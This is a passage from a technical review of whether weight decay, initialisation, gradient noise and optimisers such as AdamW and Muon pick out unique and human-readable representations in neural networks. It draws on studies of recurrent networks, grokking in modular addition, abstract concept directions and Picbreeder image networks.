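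In the largest comparison, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Huang, Singh and colleagues trained 3,400 networks without weight decay, 50 for each condition, on four tasks: remembering the last signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. To compare dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts each network's next state, then measured how far apart the rules were after rotating them to match as closely as possible. Different networks were about ten times further apart than two samples of activity from the same network.

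They then penalised the recurrent weights with either the nuclear norm or an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to zero. In all four tasks, both penalties made the networks more alike in their dynamics, their weights and their errors on trials longer than those in training. The result for weights is the least convincing, because the penalties shrink the weights and small matrices are bound to be close together.

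These results do not carry over to an L2 penalty, which Huang and colleagues did not test. An L2 penalty equals a nuclear-norm penalty only when the network stores a matrix as a product of two others, as attention does, but the recurrent matrix is usually stored as a single matrix. In the simplest linear regression, with whitened inputs, an L2 penalty on a single matrix divides every singular value by $1+\lambda$, so it shrinks the weak ones without removing them, whereas a penalty on two factors removes them.

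Networks with more similar dynamics also do not necessarily have more similar representations. Huang and colleagues compared hidden activity using a measure that ignores most linear differences between networks. Changes that made dynamics more alike did not consistently make hidden activity more alike on this measure. Harder tasks made dynamics more alike but weights less alike. Wider networks were more alike in dynamics, weights and behaviour when the researchers held constant how strongly training changes a network's features. This is compatible with Theiss and colleagues' finding that width increases the range of *possible* representations, because training may reach only a small part of that range.

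On some tasks, networks learn almost the same solution even without a penalty. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks, with ten random seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. On each task, all 40 learned essentially the same solution. For instance, the networks trained to remember three binary signals used eight stable states arranged like the corners of a cube.

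The researchers then trained more networks with a penalty on hidden activity that could linearly predict the earlier networks' activity. The penalty exempted the part of the activity that directly produces the output. The new networks solved the same tasks with oscillations instead of stable states. They usually did slightly worse under ordinary conditions, but some did better when the inputs were very noisy. Agreement among 40 networks therefore shows which solution training tends to find, but does not rule out other solutions.

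On other tasks, the solution varies more between networks. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 neurons each to switch between four rhythms, again with no weight penalty. In every network, a distinct group of neurons produced the slowest rhythm, but the way the networks switched between rhythms varied. Some switches activated different neurons, some shifted the average activity, and some changed the timing between neurons so that a rhythm cancelled out in the output.

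### Small weights or small activity

Part of the uniqueness result also holds for linear recurrent networks. If two such networks respond identically to every input sequence and have no more neurons than necessary, an invertible map $Q$ turns the hidden activity of one into that of the other. Any such map is a stretch followed by a rotation. As we apply the stretch gradually, each squared weight grows or shrinks exponentially or stays constant, so the sum of squared weights is convex. If both networks have the smallest possible sum, the sum must stay constant throughout, which is possible only if the stretch changes no weights. The networks then differ by at most a rotation, so their RSMs match at every time step.

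This argument compares networks that compute the same function, but a memory task usually specifies the output at only a few moments. In *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied a linear network that receives a single number and must output it after a delay $\tau$. Its output at other times doesn't matter. They fixed the length of the readout vector $c$ at 1 and penalised the recurrent and input weights, the total squared activity over time, or a mixture of the two.

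With only the weight penalty, the best recurrent matrix is the rank-1 matrix $\alpha cc^{\top}$. The network stores the number along a single direction, $c$, and reads the output from the same direction. For delays of at least 1 (in units of the neurons' decay time), $\alpha$ approaches 1 and the activity barely fades. The squared weights then sum to about 2. This solution is unique up to the choice of direction for $c$, and it is very easy to interpret.

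The activity penalty favours a different mechanism, a chain of neurons that passes the signal along and amplifies it. A network with $N$ neurons must have a total squared activity of at least $\tau/N$, and the chain comes within a factor of about 3 of this bound. For a delay of 10 and 100 neurons, the chain's total squared activity is about 0.31, whereas holding the number steady would take 10 during the delay alone. But the chain's squared weights sum to more than 18,000. The two minimum-norm rules give different algorithms here, not just different similarities between inputs as in two-layer linear networks.

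The low-activity solutions are also harder to interpret. Activity varies mostly along the readout direction, but early in the delay, small disturbances along other directions, where activity varies much less, have the largest effect on the output. Researchers often study only the directions with the most variation, so they would miss these other directions.

These solutions are fragile as well. If $E_x$ is the total squared activity for a stored number of typical size and $E_q$ measures how strongly noise in the neurons disturbs the output, then

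$$E_xE_q\ge\tau^2 .$$

In the example, the chain's $E_q$ must be more than 300. In two-layer linear networks, by contrast, noise in the weights favoured low activity. The comparison is not exact, because the first result concerns noisy neurons rather than noisy weights, but it does mean we cannot assume that robustness to noise selects the same representation in both kinds of network.

No theorem yet shows that an L2 penalty gives nonlinear recurrent networks a unique RSM, so the evidence is experimental. Qian and Pehlevan trained tanh networks to remember either 1 or −1. With a strong weight penalty, the networks had low-rank recurrent weights and a separate stable state for each number. When the weight penalty was below a certain strength relative to the activity penalty, the networks had no such stable states and relied on brief, precisely timed bursts of activity.

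## Whether training reaches the minimum-norm solution

Even if an L2 penalty has a single best representation, training may never reach it. The result also depends on the size of the starting weights, the length of the run, gradient noise and the optimiser. Only some of these lead to the same solution as the penalty.

### The starting weights

Gradient descent can find small weights without any penalty. Under gradient flow, an idealisation in which training uses tiny steps and has no noise, each weight in the chain of two weights whose product should be 6 changes at a rate proportional to the other. The difference $w_1^2-w_2^2$ therefore keeps its starting value.

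| Starting weights | Final weights | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.2) | (2.45, 2.45) | 12.0 |
| (5, 1) | (5.04, 1.19) | 26.8 |
| (10, 0) | (10.02, 0.60) | 100.7 |

Training from the small initialization ends almost exactly at the minimum-weight-norm solution. When training starts from (10, 0), the incoming weight hardly changes, and nearly all the learning happens in the readout weight.

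The same law holds for whole matrices. As Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, gradient flow in a linear network preserves $W_2^{\top}W_2-W_1W_1^{\top}$, so the final weights depend on the initial ones. Suppose the two-item network starts with readout weights of zero and with the hidden representations (10, 0) for item A and (10, 10) for item B. Training changes the incoming weights by less than 1%, and the cosine similarity of the two items stays at its initial value of about 0.71. If the starting weights are tiny instead, the layers end up nearly balanced and the similarity is close to zero.

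Balanced layers have the smallest weights for the function they compute, but another function that fits the data might need smaller ones. When the weights start small, gradient descent strengthens each channel at a rate proportional to its current strength, so it fits the strongest channels first and tends toward low-rank maps. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) points out that, contrary to a 2017 conjecture, the result is not always the map with the smallest nuclear norm. Starting with small weights therefore resembles an L2 penalty but is not equivalent to one.

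A penalty can make the starting weights matter less. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved a linear model with a penalty on the readout weights, assuming that the readout is always the best one for the current hidden layer. They asked whether the direction that separates squares from circles is the same for red objects as for blue ones. The final agreement between the two directions depends only on the inputs and targets, for any nonzero starting weights, but the size of those weights affects how high the agreement gets during training. The model only approaches the final value, because its hidden activity grows forever. A network that stops training earlier may still show the effects of its starting weights.

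### How long a weak penalty takes

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that, under mild conditions, gradient flow with a weak L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$ has two stages. The weights first settle where they would have settled without the penalty. Then, over a time of order $1/\lambda$, they drift along the set of solutions in the direction that reduces their sum of squares.

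*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the drift with a linear model that has three weights and one training example. The inputs are all 1 and the target is 3, so any three weights that add up to 3 fit the example exactly. Training quickly reaches one of these solutions, and the weights then move slowly and directly toward (1, 1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm.

The slow stage can take longer than a training run. Two linear layers lose their imbalance at the same rate as an attention head's query and key matrices. With a step size of 0.001 and $\lambda=0.0001$, removing 99% of the imbalance takes about 23 million steps. The training loss barely changes meanwhile, as in the slow rotation under unequal penalties.

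### Noise as a second penalty

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, so its steps are noisy. The noise gives training its own preference among exact solutions. To a first approximation, SGD with step size $\eta$ behaves like gradient flow on

$$L(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla\ell_B(\theta)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $L$ is the average loss and $\ell_B$ is the loss on one batch. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, call this the entropic loss and derive it by comparing a finite step with the curved path that gradient flow would take. At an exact minimum of $L$ the average gradient is zero, but the gradients of single batches usually aren't. The added term favours solutions where they are small.

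Suppose the targets contain random errors $\varepsilon$ that are independent of the inputs. For a two-layer linear network that has learned the correct map, the average squared gradient of a single example is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert h\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert W_2^{\top}\varepsilon\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the hidden activity. If every output is equally noisy, this is a penalty on hidden activity and readout weights, so gradient noise selects the minimum-representation-norm geometry, up to an overall scale. Deliberate noise in the weights had the same effect.

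In the chain of two weights, the noise and the L2 penalty both favor equal weights. When the inputs overlap, they can favor different weights, in the same way as the two minimum-norm rules.

### Why noisy training can align different networks

Ziyin and Chuang used the entropic loss to study the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that large models develop similar representations even when their designs and data differ. In their model, a deep linear network sits between two fixed invertible matrices, which stand for the rest of a larger network. Two such networks may differ in width, depth and fixed matrices, and their inputs may differ by an invertible linear map. Ziyin and Chuang proved that at the minimum of the entropic loss, as the step size approaches zero, all hidden layers of both networks have the same RSM up to a constant factor.

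The proof starts from the fact that the lowest average loss fixes the map each network computes, so the only remaining output errors are the errors in the targets. One can still insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between neighbouring layers. Doing so leaves the output alone but changes the gradients of the two layers in opposite ways. If $G_i$ is the gradient for layer $i$'s weights, the total squared gradient is smallest when

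$$\mathbb{E}[G_iG_i^{\top}]=\mathbb{E}[G_{i+1}^{\top}G_{i+1}].$$

Each gradient is the product of the activity entering a layer and an error signal coming back from the output. The target errors are independent of the inputs, so these two factors can be averaged separately. The condition then becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[hh^{\top}]\propto\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}],$$

where $h$ is a layer's activity and $g$ is the error signal at that layer. The activity depends on the earlier layers and the error signal on the later ones, and the task fixes the combined effect of both. Let $M$ be the correct map for the original inputs $X$, and let $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ be the covariance of the target errors. With $C=\Sigma_\varepsilon^{1/2}M\Sigma_{xx}^{1/2}$, every layer's RSM is proportional to

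$$X^{\top}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}(C^{\top}C)^{1/2}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}X .$$

The formula does not include the fixed matrices, the layer's position, or the version of the inputs that the network received. Each hidden layer can still be rotated freely.

Weight decay breaks this alignment because it balances the sizes of the weights instead of the gradients. Suppose two networks with one hidden layer each have to output an object's size and brightness. Their targets are the same, but the second network's brightness inputs are four times larger because they use different units. With a weak L2 penalty and no noise, the first network's hidden layer represents the two properties equally strongly, while the second's represents brightness twice as strongly as size. With gradient noise alone, their RSMs would match.

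For a given dataset and depth, weight decay still selects one RSM in a linear network, but it differs from the one the noise selects. The noise geometry has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the units of the inputs, but it does depend on the targets. Ziyin and Chuang show that applying an invertible map to the targets can also break the alignment.

The theorem relies on the strong assumptions that the networks are linear, that training reaches a global minimum, and that the target errors affect every output and are independent of the inputs. If a network cannot fit the true relationship, its errors depend on the inputs and the proof fails. A network that fits every training target exactly has no errors, so the entropic term is zero for all such solutions and does not favor any of them. Ziyin and Chuang also acknowledge that alignment between real models is weak, at around 0.2 on a scale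 where 1 is perfect.

### Learning to copy the input

Arditi and colleagues tested the competition between noise and weight decay on a network that only has to copy its input. It has two linear layers with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output:

$$f(x)=(I+W_2)(I+W_1)x .$$

The targets were copies of the inputs with random errors added, and training drew new examples at every step. Setting both weight matrices to zero solves the task with the smallest weights, but the first layer can also apply any invertible map if the second undoes it.

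When the errors were equally large in every output, training without weight decay produced a first layer close to a rotation or reflection, which varied from run to run. With weight decay, the first layer came close to leaving its input unchanged. The penalty could remove the rotation here because it applies to $W_1$, which is the difference between the layer and one that copies its input. In a linear layer without a skip connection, every rotation has the same penalty.

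When the training targets for some outputs had larger errors than others, the network did not reach the zero-weight solution even with weight decay. Without weight decay, the first layer multiplied each input by the fourth root of the variance of the corresponding target error, where the variances average 1. An input whose target has an error variance of 0.1 is multiplied by 0.56. With a penalty of 0.01 times the sum of squared weights, the theory gives 0.86 for this experiment's settings. The factor approaches 1 as the penalty grows but never reaches it. Someone examining the hidden layer might think that some inputs are more important to the network, when the difference in scale only reflects errors in the training targets.

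The result of training also depends on how the weights are represented. Arditi and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as the product of two trainable matrices, which doesn't change the functions the network can compute. Noise alone then drove the product to zero, without weight decay. Their theory closely matched most of these experiments, but it was less accurate when the inputs and the target errors varied most along different directions. It does not cover momentum, adaptive optimisers or repeated passes through a fixed dataset.

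### AdamW limits the largest weight

Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so steady gradients move every weight by about $\eta$ per step. With AdamW's separate shrinkage, the update is roughly

$$w\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)w\mp\eta=(1-\eta\lambda)w+\eta\lambda\left(\mp\frac{1}{\lambda}\right).$$

The new weight is a weighted average of the old weight and either $1/\lambda$ or $-1/\lambda$, so it stays between those limits. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proved that if AdamW uses the whole dataset at every step and converges, it converges to a point that meets the standard first-order conditions for minimising the loss with every weight between $-1/\lambda$ and $1/\lambda$. The proof requires some conditions on the optimiser's settings and does not show that AdamW converges.

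An L2 penalty pushes every nonzero weight toward zero, but this limit rules out only solutions with a weight that exceeds it. With the common decay of 0.1, the limit is 10. The two solutions to the two-item task whose L2 penalties are 10 and 15 contain no weight larger than 2, so both are allowed. The theorem therefore does not predict Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that AdamW balances attention matrices. The limit is also not exact in practice. In a small language model, Xie and Li found that weights could exceed it under Adam's default averaging settings, and they expect very noisy gradients to keep weights well below it.

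Rotating the hidden layer changes the largest weight but not the sum of squares, so a tight limit on the largest weight could favour some neuron axes over others. In the two-item task, though, it favours the wrong axes. The readable code, in which each neuron responds to one item, needs a weight of 2. The code rotated by 45 degrees needs no weight above 1.41, because it spreads item A over both neurons. If the limit were exactly 1.41, both neurons would respond equally strongly to each item in every exact solution.

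Muon, a newer optimiser, updates each weight matrix as a whole, keeping the gradient matrix's singular vectors but making all its nonzero singular values equal. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) showed in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that Muon with weight decay minimises the loss while limiting each weight matrix's largest singular value to $1/\lambda$. Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026) report in *Muown* that without the decay, the largest singular value drifts upward during training. Rotations don't change singular values, so this limit does not favour any neuron axes. It also need not determine the RSM. For the two-item task, the tightest possible limit is 2, which makes the items orthogonal but allows item B's activity to have any size from 0.5 to 2.

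### Adam and the neuron axes

Adam's updates depend on the neuron axes, even without weight decay. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function, but with one copy's query and key matrices rotated relative to the other's. Under plain SGD, the two copies stayed equivalent apart from rounding errors. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end their query-key products differed by 56%. As Singh notes, shrinking all the weights equally commutes with a rotation, so this dependence comes from Adam's gradient scaling, not from the decay.

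A neuron axis can stand out because of the optimiser, without representing any particular property of the input. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) traces unusually large activity in single neurons of transformers to the way Adam scales gradients along the neuron axes. Scaling the gradients along rotated axes instead largely removed these outliers.

Adam's scaling also weakens the preference for low rank. Singh used several optimisers to reconstruct a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from incomplete measurements, with no penalty. Adam's solutions had an effective rank of 14.5 and an error of 57%, compared with 5.4 and 20% for a version with one shared scale for all the weights.

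The way weight decay is applied can also change the geometry. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained about 3,900 image classifiers for *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*. Neural collapse often appeared when Adam had an L2 term in its gradient, but not under AdamW, which applies decay separately from the gradient. The symmetric form of collapse requires the readout weights to sum to zero across classes. Under plain SGD, the usual classification loss has no effect on this sum, so weight decay shrinks it steadily. AdamW's scaling of individual gradients disturbs the sum, and the separate decay does not reliably return it to zero. Results about collapse under an L2 penalty therefore may not apply to networks trained with AdamW.

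### Checking a trained network

Every minimum-weight-norm solution of a linear network is balanced, so comparing neighbouring layers is one way to check whether training has reached one, though a coarse comparison can miss a lot. The table shows the two-item solution with a penalty of 15 and rescaled versions of it that have the same output.

| Version | What is balanced | Cosine similarity of A and B | Sum of squares |
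|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 0.71 | 15 |
| Whole layers rescaled | Layer totals | 0.71 | 14.7 |
| Each neuron rescaled | Layer totals and each neuron | 0.53 | 13.4 |
| Minimum-weight-norm solution | The full matrices | 0 | 10 |

For two linear layers, or the query and key matrices of an attention head without positional rotation, a better check is to divide the sum of squared weights by twice the nuclear norm of their product. The ratio is 1 only when the sum is as small as possible for that product. It is 1.5 for the original solution in the table.

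In ReLU networks, balanced neurons can still be useless. For example, suppose we add two copies of the neuron ReLU(x + 3) to the network for $|x|$, with readout weights of √10 and −√10. The copies cancel in the output. Each is balanced, but together they raise the sum of squares from 4 to 44. With one hidden layer, we can compare the sum of squares with the lower bound given by the function's creases, but no similar formula exists for deep ReLU networks in general.

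Even a ratio of 1 does not show that the penalty produced the solution, since small starting weights also lead to balance. A different function might still fit the data with smaller weights. In normalised layers, the size of the weights is only weak evidence about the representation. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) shows that AdamW drives such layers toward a common ratio of gradient size to weight size, so similar norms across layers may be due only to the optimiser.

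Another check is to train several networks from different random seeds and compare their RSMs. Agreement is some evidence that training reached the minimum-norm solution, but it can have other causes. In a very wide layer with large starting weights, for example, random differences between neurons average out. With 10,000 random linear neurons, the cosine similarity between the layer's responses to two inputs typically varies by only about 0.01 between seeds. The RSMs then agree because they all start out close to the similarities between the inputs, and training hardly changes the RSMs. Varying the size of the starting weights, the step size and the batch size as well as the seed would help to detect this.

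Disagreement between runs is also ambiguous, because several RSMs can tie for the smallest weights, as with the tent function. Matching training losses do not show that two runs learned the same geometry. Two of Zhao and colleagues' classifier runs differed only in momentum and reached almost the same loss, but had clearly different geometry in the last layer.

A more direct test is to apply an exact symmetry that changes a trained network's RSM, then resume training. If the original RSM returns, something in training favours it. Repeating the test without the L2 penalty would help show whether the penalty or gradient noise is responsible. If the RSM does not return, the run may have been too short, since a weak penalty can take millions of steps to have an effect.

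## Whether people can read the representation that is selected

Even if training reaches the representation that an L2 penalty favours, people may not be able to understand it. Few experiments test this directly. The closest evidence comes from detailed studies of small networks, mostly trained on tasks where researchers could say in advance what a good explanation would look like.

### Adding on a circle

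Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 12, 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers train a network on some of the pairs in the addition table and test it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that the numbers have an order. Small transformers often fit the training pairs quickly, fail on the others for a long time, and then rather suddenly get them right. Researchers call this grokking.

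Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a transformer gets the answer. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The transformer uses several circles at once, and its score for a candidate answer $c$ is roughly

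$$\sum_k\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p},$$

where $p$ is the modulus. Each frequency $k$ stands for one circle, on which consecutive numbers are $k/p$ of a full turn apart.

Only the right answer gets the highest possible score, 1, on every circle. With a modulus of 113, the answers next to it score 0.998 at frequency 1, so that circle alone barely separates them from the right answer, but they score −0.94 at frequency 50. Other wrong answers score close to 1 at frequency 50 but lower on other circles.

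A simplified network shows how neurons can add angles. Suppose each hidden neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU, and let $\omega=2\pi k/p$. A neuron that follows the frequency $k$ computes

$$\left(\cos(\omega a+\varphi)+\cos(\omega b+\psi)\right)^2 .$$

Expanding the square gives a product of two cosines, which equals

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)+\varphi+\psi)+\cos(\omega(a-b)+\varphi-\psi).$$

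The first term depends on the sum $a+b$, as the task requires. If the readout weight for answer $c$ is $\cos(\omega c+\varphi+\psi)$ and many neurons have evenly spread values of $\varphi$ and $\psi$, the unwanted terms cancel, leaving a term proportional to $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$.

This is a success for interpretability because the explanation is short and covers both what the parts of the network stand for and how they produce the answer.

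### What weight decay contributes

The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained did not grok without weight decay or other regularisation, and they took much longer to grok when the decay was weaker. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes grokking in two-layer networks as a three-stage process in which weight decay removes the frequencies that the final algorithm does not use. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold for forming the Fourier structure, the pattern of waves at particular frequencies.

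Weight decay is not always necessary for grokking, however. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) mentions an earlier report of grokking without it. The clearest comparison is in *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), for which Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on division modulo 97. They trained on half of the 9,312 problems and counted a network as having grokked when it got at least 99% of the others right.

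| Training | Runs that grokked | Median steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay of 0.03 | 8 of 8 | 98,000 |
| No weight decay | 8 of 8 | 1,255,000 |
| No weight decay, learned penalty on attention | 8 of 8 | 16,000 |

The learned penalty measures how much of the transformer's attention patterns a second, smaller network fails to reconstruct after compressing them. On this task, weight decay sped up grokking about 13-fold, but a different constraint sped it up far more.

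Accuracy does not show that the slower networks were equally readable, because a network could get every answer right and still contain leftover frequencies. These runs also used AdamW, so they did not directly test an L2 penalty.

### The margin theorem needs a different norm

In *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied networks like the simplified one above, trained on the whole addition table. They proved that in every such network with the largest worst-case margin for a given size of weights, each active neuron follows one frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. The margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong one.

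The theorem measures size by taking the length of each neuron's vector of all its weights and adding up the cubes of these lengths, whereas an L2 penalty adds up the squares. When a neuron squares its input, doubling all its weights multiplies its contribution to the output by eight, so its contribution is proportional to the cube of its length. For example, two identical neurons of length 1 can be replaced by a single neuron of length 1.26. The cubes add up to 2 in both cases, but the squares add up to 2 for the pair and 1.59 for the single neuron. An L2 penalty would therefore favour concentrating the computation in fewer neurons, and the theorem does not describe the solutions that the penalty selects.

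For ReLU neurons, the contribution grows with the square of the length, so the matching measure would be the sum of squares. But the proof does not cover ReLU neurons, and its prediction differs from what Nanda and colleagues saw. The transformer they analysed relied on five of the 56 frequencies that exist for a modulus of 113.

The choice of those five frequencies is arbitrary. If $a+b=c$ modulo a prime, then $ka+kb=kc$ as well, so one can relabel every number by multiplying it by $k$ and rearrange the input and output weights to match. The rearranged network still gets the whole addition table right, and its sum of squared weights is the same. A network with five frequencies has 56 such versions, each with a different set of frequencies. The numbers 3 and 4 have almost the same position on the circle at frequency 1 and are nearly opposite at frequency 50, but this difference has nothing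 to do with addition.

### Two algorithms or one

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes in the settings or starting weights can lead networks to learn different algorithms for the same addition task. The "clock" algorithm represents the two numbers as points on a circle and multiplies their coordinates, as the angle-addition formulas require. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points and uses the direction of their midpoint.

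On the clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies at 210°, and doubling that angle gives 420°, or 60°, as before. But the midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the circle, which has no angle to double. The pizza algorithm therefore needs other circles for pairs that are opposite on this one.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) later argued that these solutions share one abstract algorithm. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the network combines the groups. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* similarly describes the computation as a majority vote among neurons.

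Both views can be right, since a network may follow the shared scheme while its neurons carry out the steps differently. The shared scheme may be enough to explain why the network gets addition right, but predicting which pairs it does worst on would require knowing whether it multiplies or averages.

### Several tasks at once

Many methods for reading networks look for a direction in the hidden layer that stands for a property. Such a direction is most useful if it is the same in every context. Yang and colleagues measure this in their model of squares and circles with the cosine similarity between the shape directions for red and blue objects. At a similarity of 1, the property is "abstract", meaning that a classifier trained to tell red squares from red circles can use the same direction for blue ones.

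Under their approximation for the classifier's error, a classifier that gets 2.3% of the blue objects wrong when the similarity is 1 would get 16% wrong if the similarity were 0.5 and the distances and noise stayed the same.

*A Mathematical Theory for Understanding When Abstract Representations Emerge in Neural Networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) examines when such directions arise. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, networks that reach the lowest possible loss have perfectly abstract representations in their last hidden layer, however many properties there are. The proof is about networks at that minimum, so it does not show how close training comes to it.

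In a small example of the penalty's effect, a ReLU network receives one-hot inputs for four objects: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. One output gives the shape as 1 or −1, and the other gives the colour the same way. The network can use a lookup code, in which each neuron responds to one object, or a property code, in which the four neurons respond to squares, circles, red objects and blue objects respectively. The shape directions for red and blue objects have a similarity of 0 in the lookup code and 1 in the property code. The table gives the smallest penalty for each code.

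| Hidden biases | Lookup code | Property code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Included in the penalty | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| Free of charge | 9.8 | 8.0 |

In a network without biases, both codes reach the lowest penalty, so the L2 penalty does not determine whether the network represents the properties or memorises the objects. If the penalty includes the biases, the networks with the lowest penalty contain only neurons that respond to a single property, which is about as readable as a hidden layer can be. If the penalty excludes the biases, every network with the lowest penalty is abstract, but some of its neurons may respond to both properties.

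The choice of tasks matters just as much. In the linear model that Yang and colleagues solved, the similarity at the end of training is

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}} .$$

Here $\nu_y$ is the ratio of how strongly the targets vary with a particular combination of shape and colour to how strongly they vary with shape alone. The combination is whether the object is a red square or blue circle, rather than a red circle or blue square. The same ratio for the inputs, $\nu_x$, is 1 when they are one-hot. If the outputs encode only shape and colour, $\nu_y$ is 0 and the similarity is 1. Adding a third output of the same size that encodes the combination raises $\nu_y$ to 1 and lowers the similarity to 0. If the third output is half the size, the similarity is 1/3.

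The strength of the penalty does not appear in the formula, but the model needs some penalty on the readout. Without one, the readout could fit the targets from almost any starting representation, so the hidden layer would not need to change.

Trained networks fall short of the ideal. When Yang and colleagues trained a deep image classifier on pictures of simple shapes, the similarity rose and fell during training before levelling off well below 1. They also proved that in very wide networks, concepts are less abstract after the activation function than before it, both for ReLU and for a smoother function. They found the same effect in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, where removing the nonlinearity made the classifiers transfer better. A reusable direction may therefore be easier to find before the activation function.

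Even if a representation is perfectly abstract, a person still has to work out what its directions mean. In these examples, the researchers already had names for the directions they found, because they had chosen the properties and put them in the targets. The same mathematics would apply to properties that nobody has a word for.

### Pictures with disorderly insides

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that draw almost the same picture but have very different internal representations. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture. Each hidden neuron's activity across all pixels also forms a picture, so a person can see what every part of the network does.

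The orderly networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm varied the weights and the wiring, and users could continue from one another's pictures. Kumar and colleagues took the networks for a skull, a butterfly and an apple and rewrote each as a layered network that computes the same function. For each picture, they then trained a new network with the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent on all 65,536 pixels at each of 100,000 steps to copy the picture.

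The trained copies produced the right images, but their hidden neurons were less orderly than those of the evolved networks. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry is present from the early layers onward, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular, rapidly changing patterns, and the two sides of the skull match only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas similar changes in the trained network distorted the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved network's representation a "unified factored representation" and the trained network's a "fractured entangled representation".

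This is a counterexample to the idea that a network that performs well must be readable inside, but not to the claim about L2 penalties, because the training that Kumar and colleagues describe includes no weight decay and none of their comparisons varies it. Each step also used the whole picture, so the training lacked the noise from small batches that can favour some representations over others.

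### Would a penalty have helped?

In at least one simple case, an L2 penalty favours the unified network. Two networks with two hidden layers can both compute $|x|$ using the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) in the first layer. In the unified network, one second-layer neuron adds them, so positive and negative inputs share everything after that. In the fractured network, each first-layer neuron feeds its own second-layer neuron, and only the output adds the two. The smallest possible sum of squared weights is 4.76 for the unified network and 6 for the fractured one.

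*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) compares a hand-built unified network for $|x|$ with trained ones. The experimenters repeatedly changed the target's slope from 1 to 0.25 and back, training the networks only on inputs of zero or more, then measured the error on negative inputs. The unified network forgot much less than the trained ones, provided that the slope changed in small steps. It forgot more than they did when the new target was a sawtooth, which lacks the symmetry of $|x|$. A unified representation can therefore have practical benefits, but only when the changes preserve the symmetry it is built on.

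They also penalized asymmetric hidden activity while training networks to draw the butterfly. This reduced later forgetting by 47%, whereas enforcing symmetry along the wrong axis increased it. The penalty worked because the researchers already knew which regularity to enforce. As Lehman and Stanley point out, several orderly representations may fit the same data. For example, $|x|$ coincides with part of a repeating triangle wave between −1 and 1.

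We can only guess how an L2 penalty would change the representation of the skull. Some neurons compute sines, which need large incoming weights to change rapidly, so a penalty would probably remove some of the irregular patterns. We don't know whether the remaining neurons would correspond to eyes and a mouth.

The learned penalty from the division experiment has been more promising on pictures. Sheppard and colleagues used it while training networks to copy the butterfly, and the successful networks had more symmetric neurons. The results varied with the starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The researchers did not compare the penalty with weight decay in these experiments.

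### Objections to the picture experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained skull network has an orderly representation that is rotated, so that no single neuron shows it. They plotted the principal components of each layer, which looked only slightly more orderly than the individual neurons. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, which doesn't favour the neuron axes, and the image still broke up. These results make a simple rotation unlikely but do not rule out every way of recombining the neurons. The unusual mixture of activation functions does not explain the disorder, because networks with only ReLU neurons had it too.

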